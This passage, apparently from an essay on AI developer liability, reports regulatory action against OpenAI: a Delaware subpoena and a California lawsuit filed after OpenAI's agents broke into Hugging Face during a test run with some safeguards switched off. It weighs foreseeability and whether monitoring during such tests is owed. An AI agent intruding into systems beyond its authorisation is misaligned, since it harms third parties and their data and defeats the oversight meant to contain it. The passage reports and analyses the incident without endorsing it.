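Unlike customers, regulators can compel a company to hand over its records. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The department had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

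California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation is untested. The court may have to consider whether it was reasonable to run the test with some safeguards switched off, and what else the company should have put in place. The early alerts will probably matter too, because they bear on what OpenAI could have foreseen.

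A ruling against OpenAI would give other developers a reason to keep monitoring their models during such tests, even where no statute requires it. It would help less in the dispute over CVE-2025-48757, because OpenAI built and ran the agents and chose the safeguards, so it has no customer to share the blame with. A case about an AI-built app would have to decide what duty the company behind the AI tool has to users who publish code they can't read, and to other people whose data ends up in the app.
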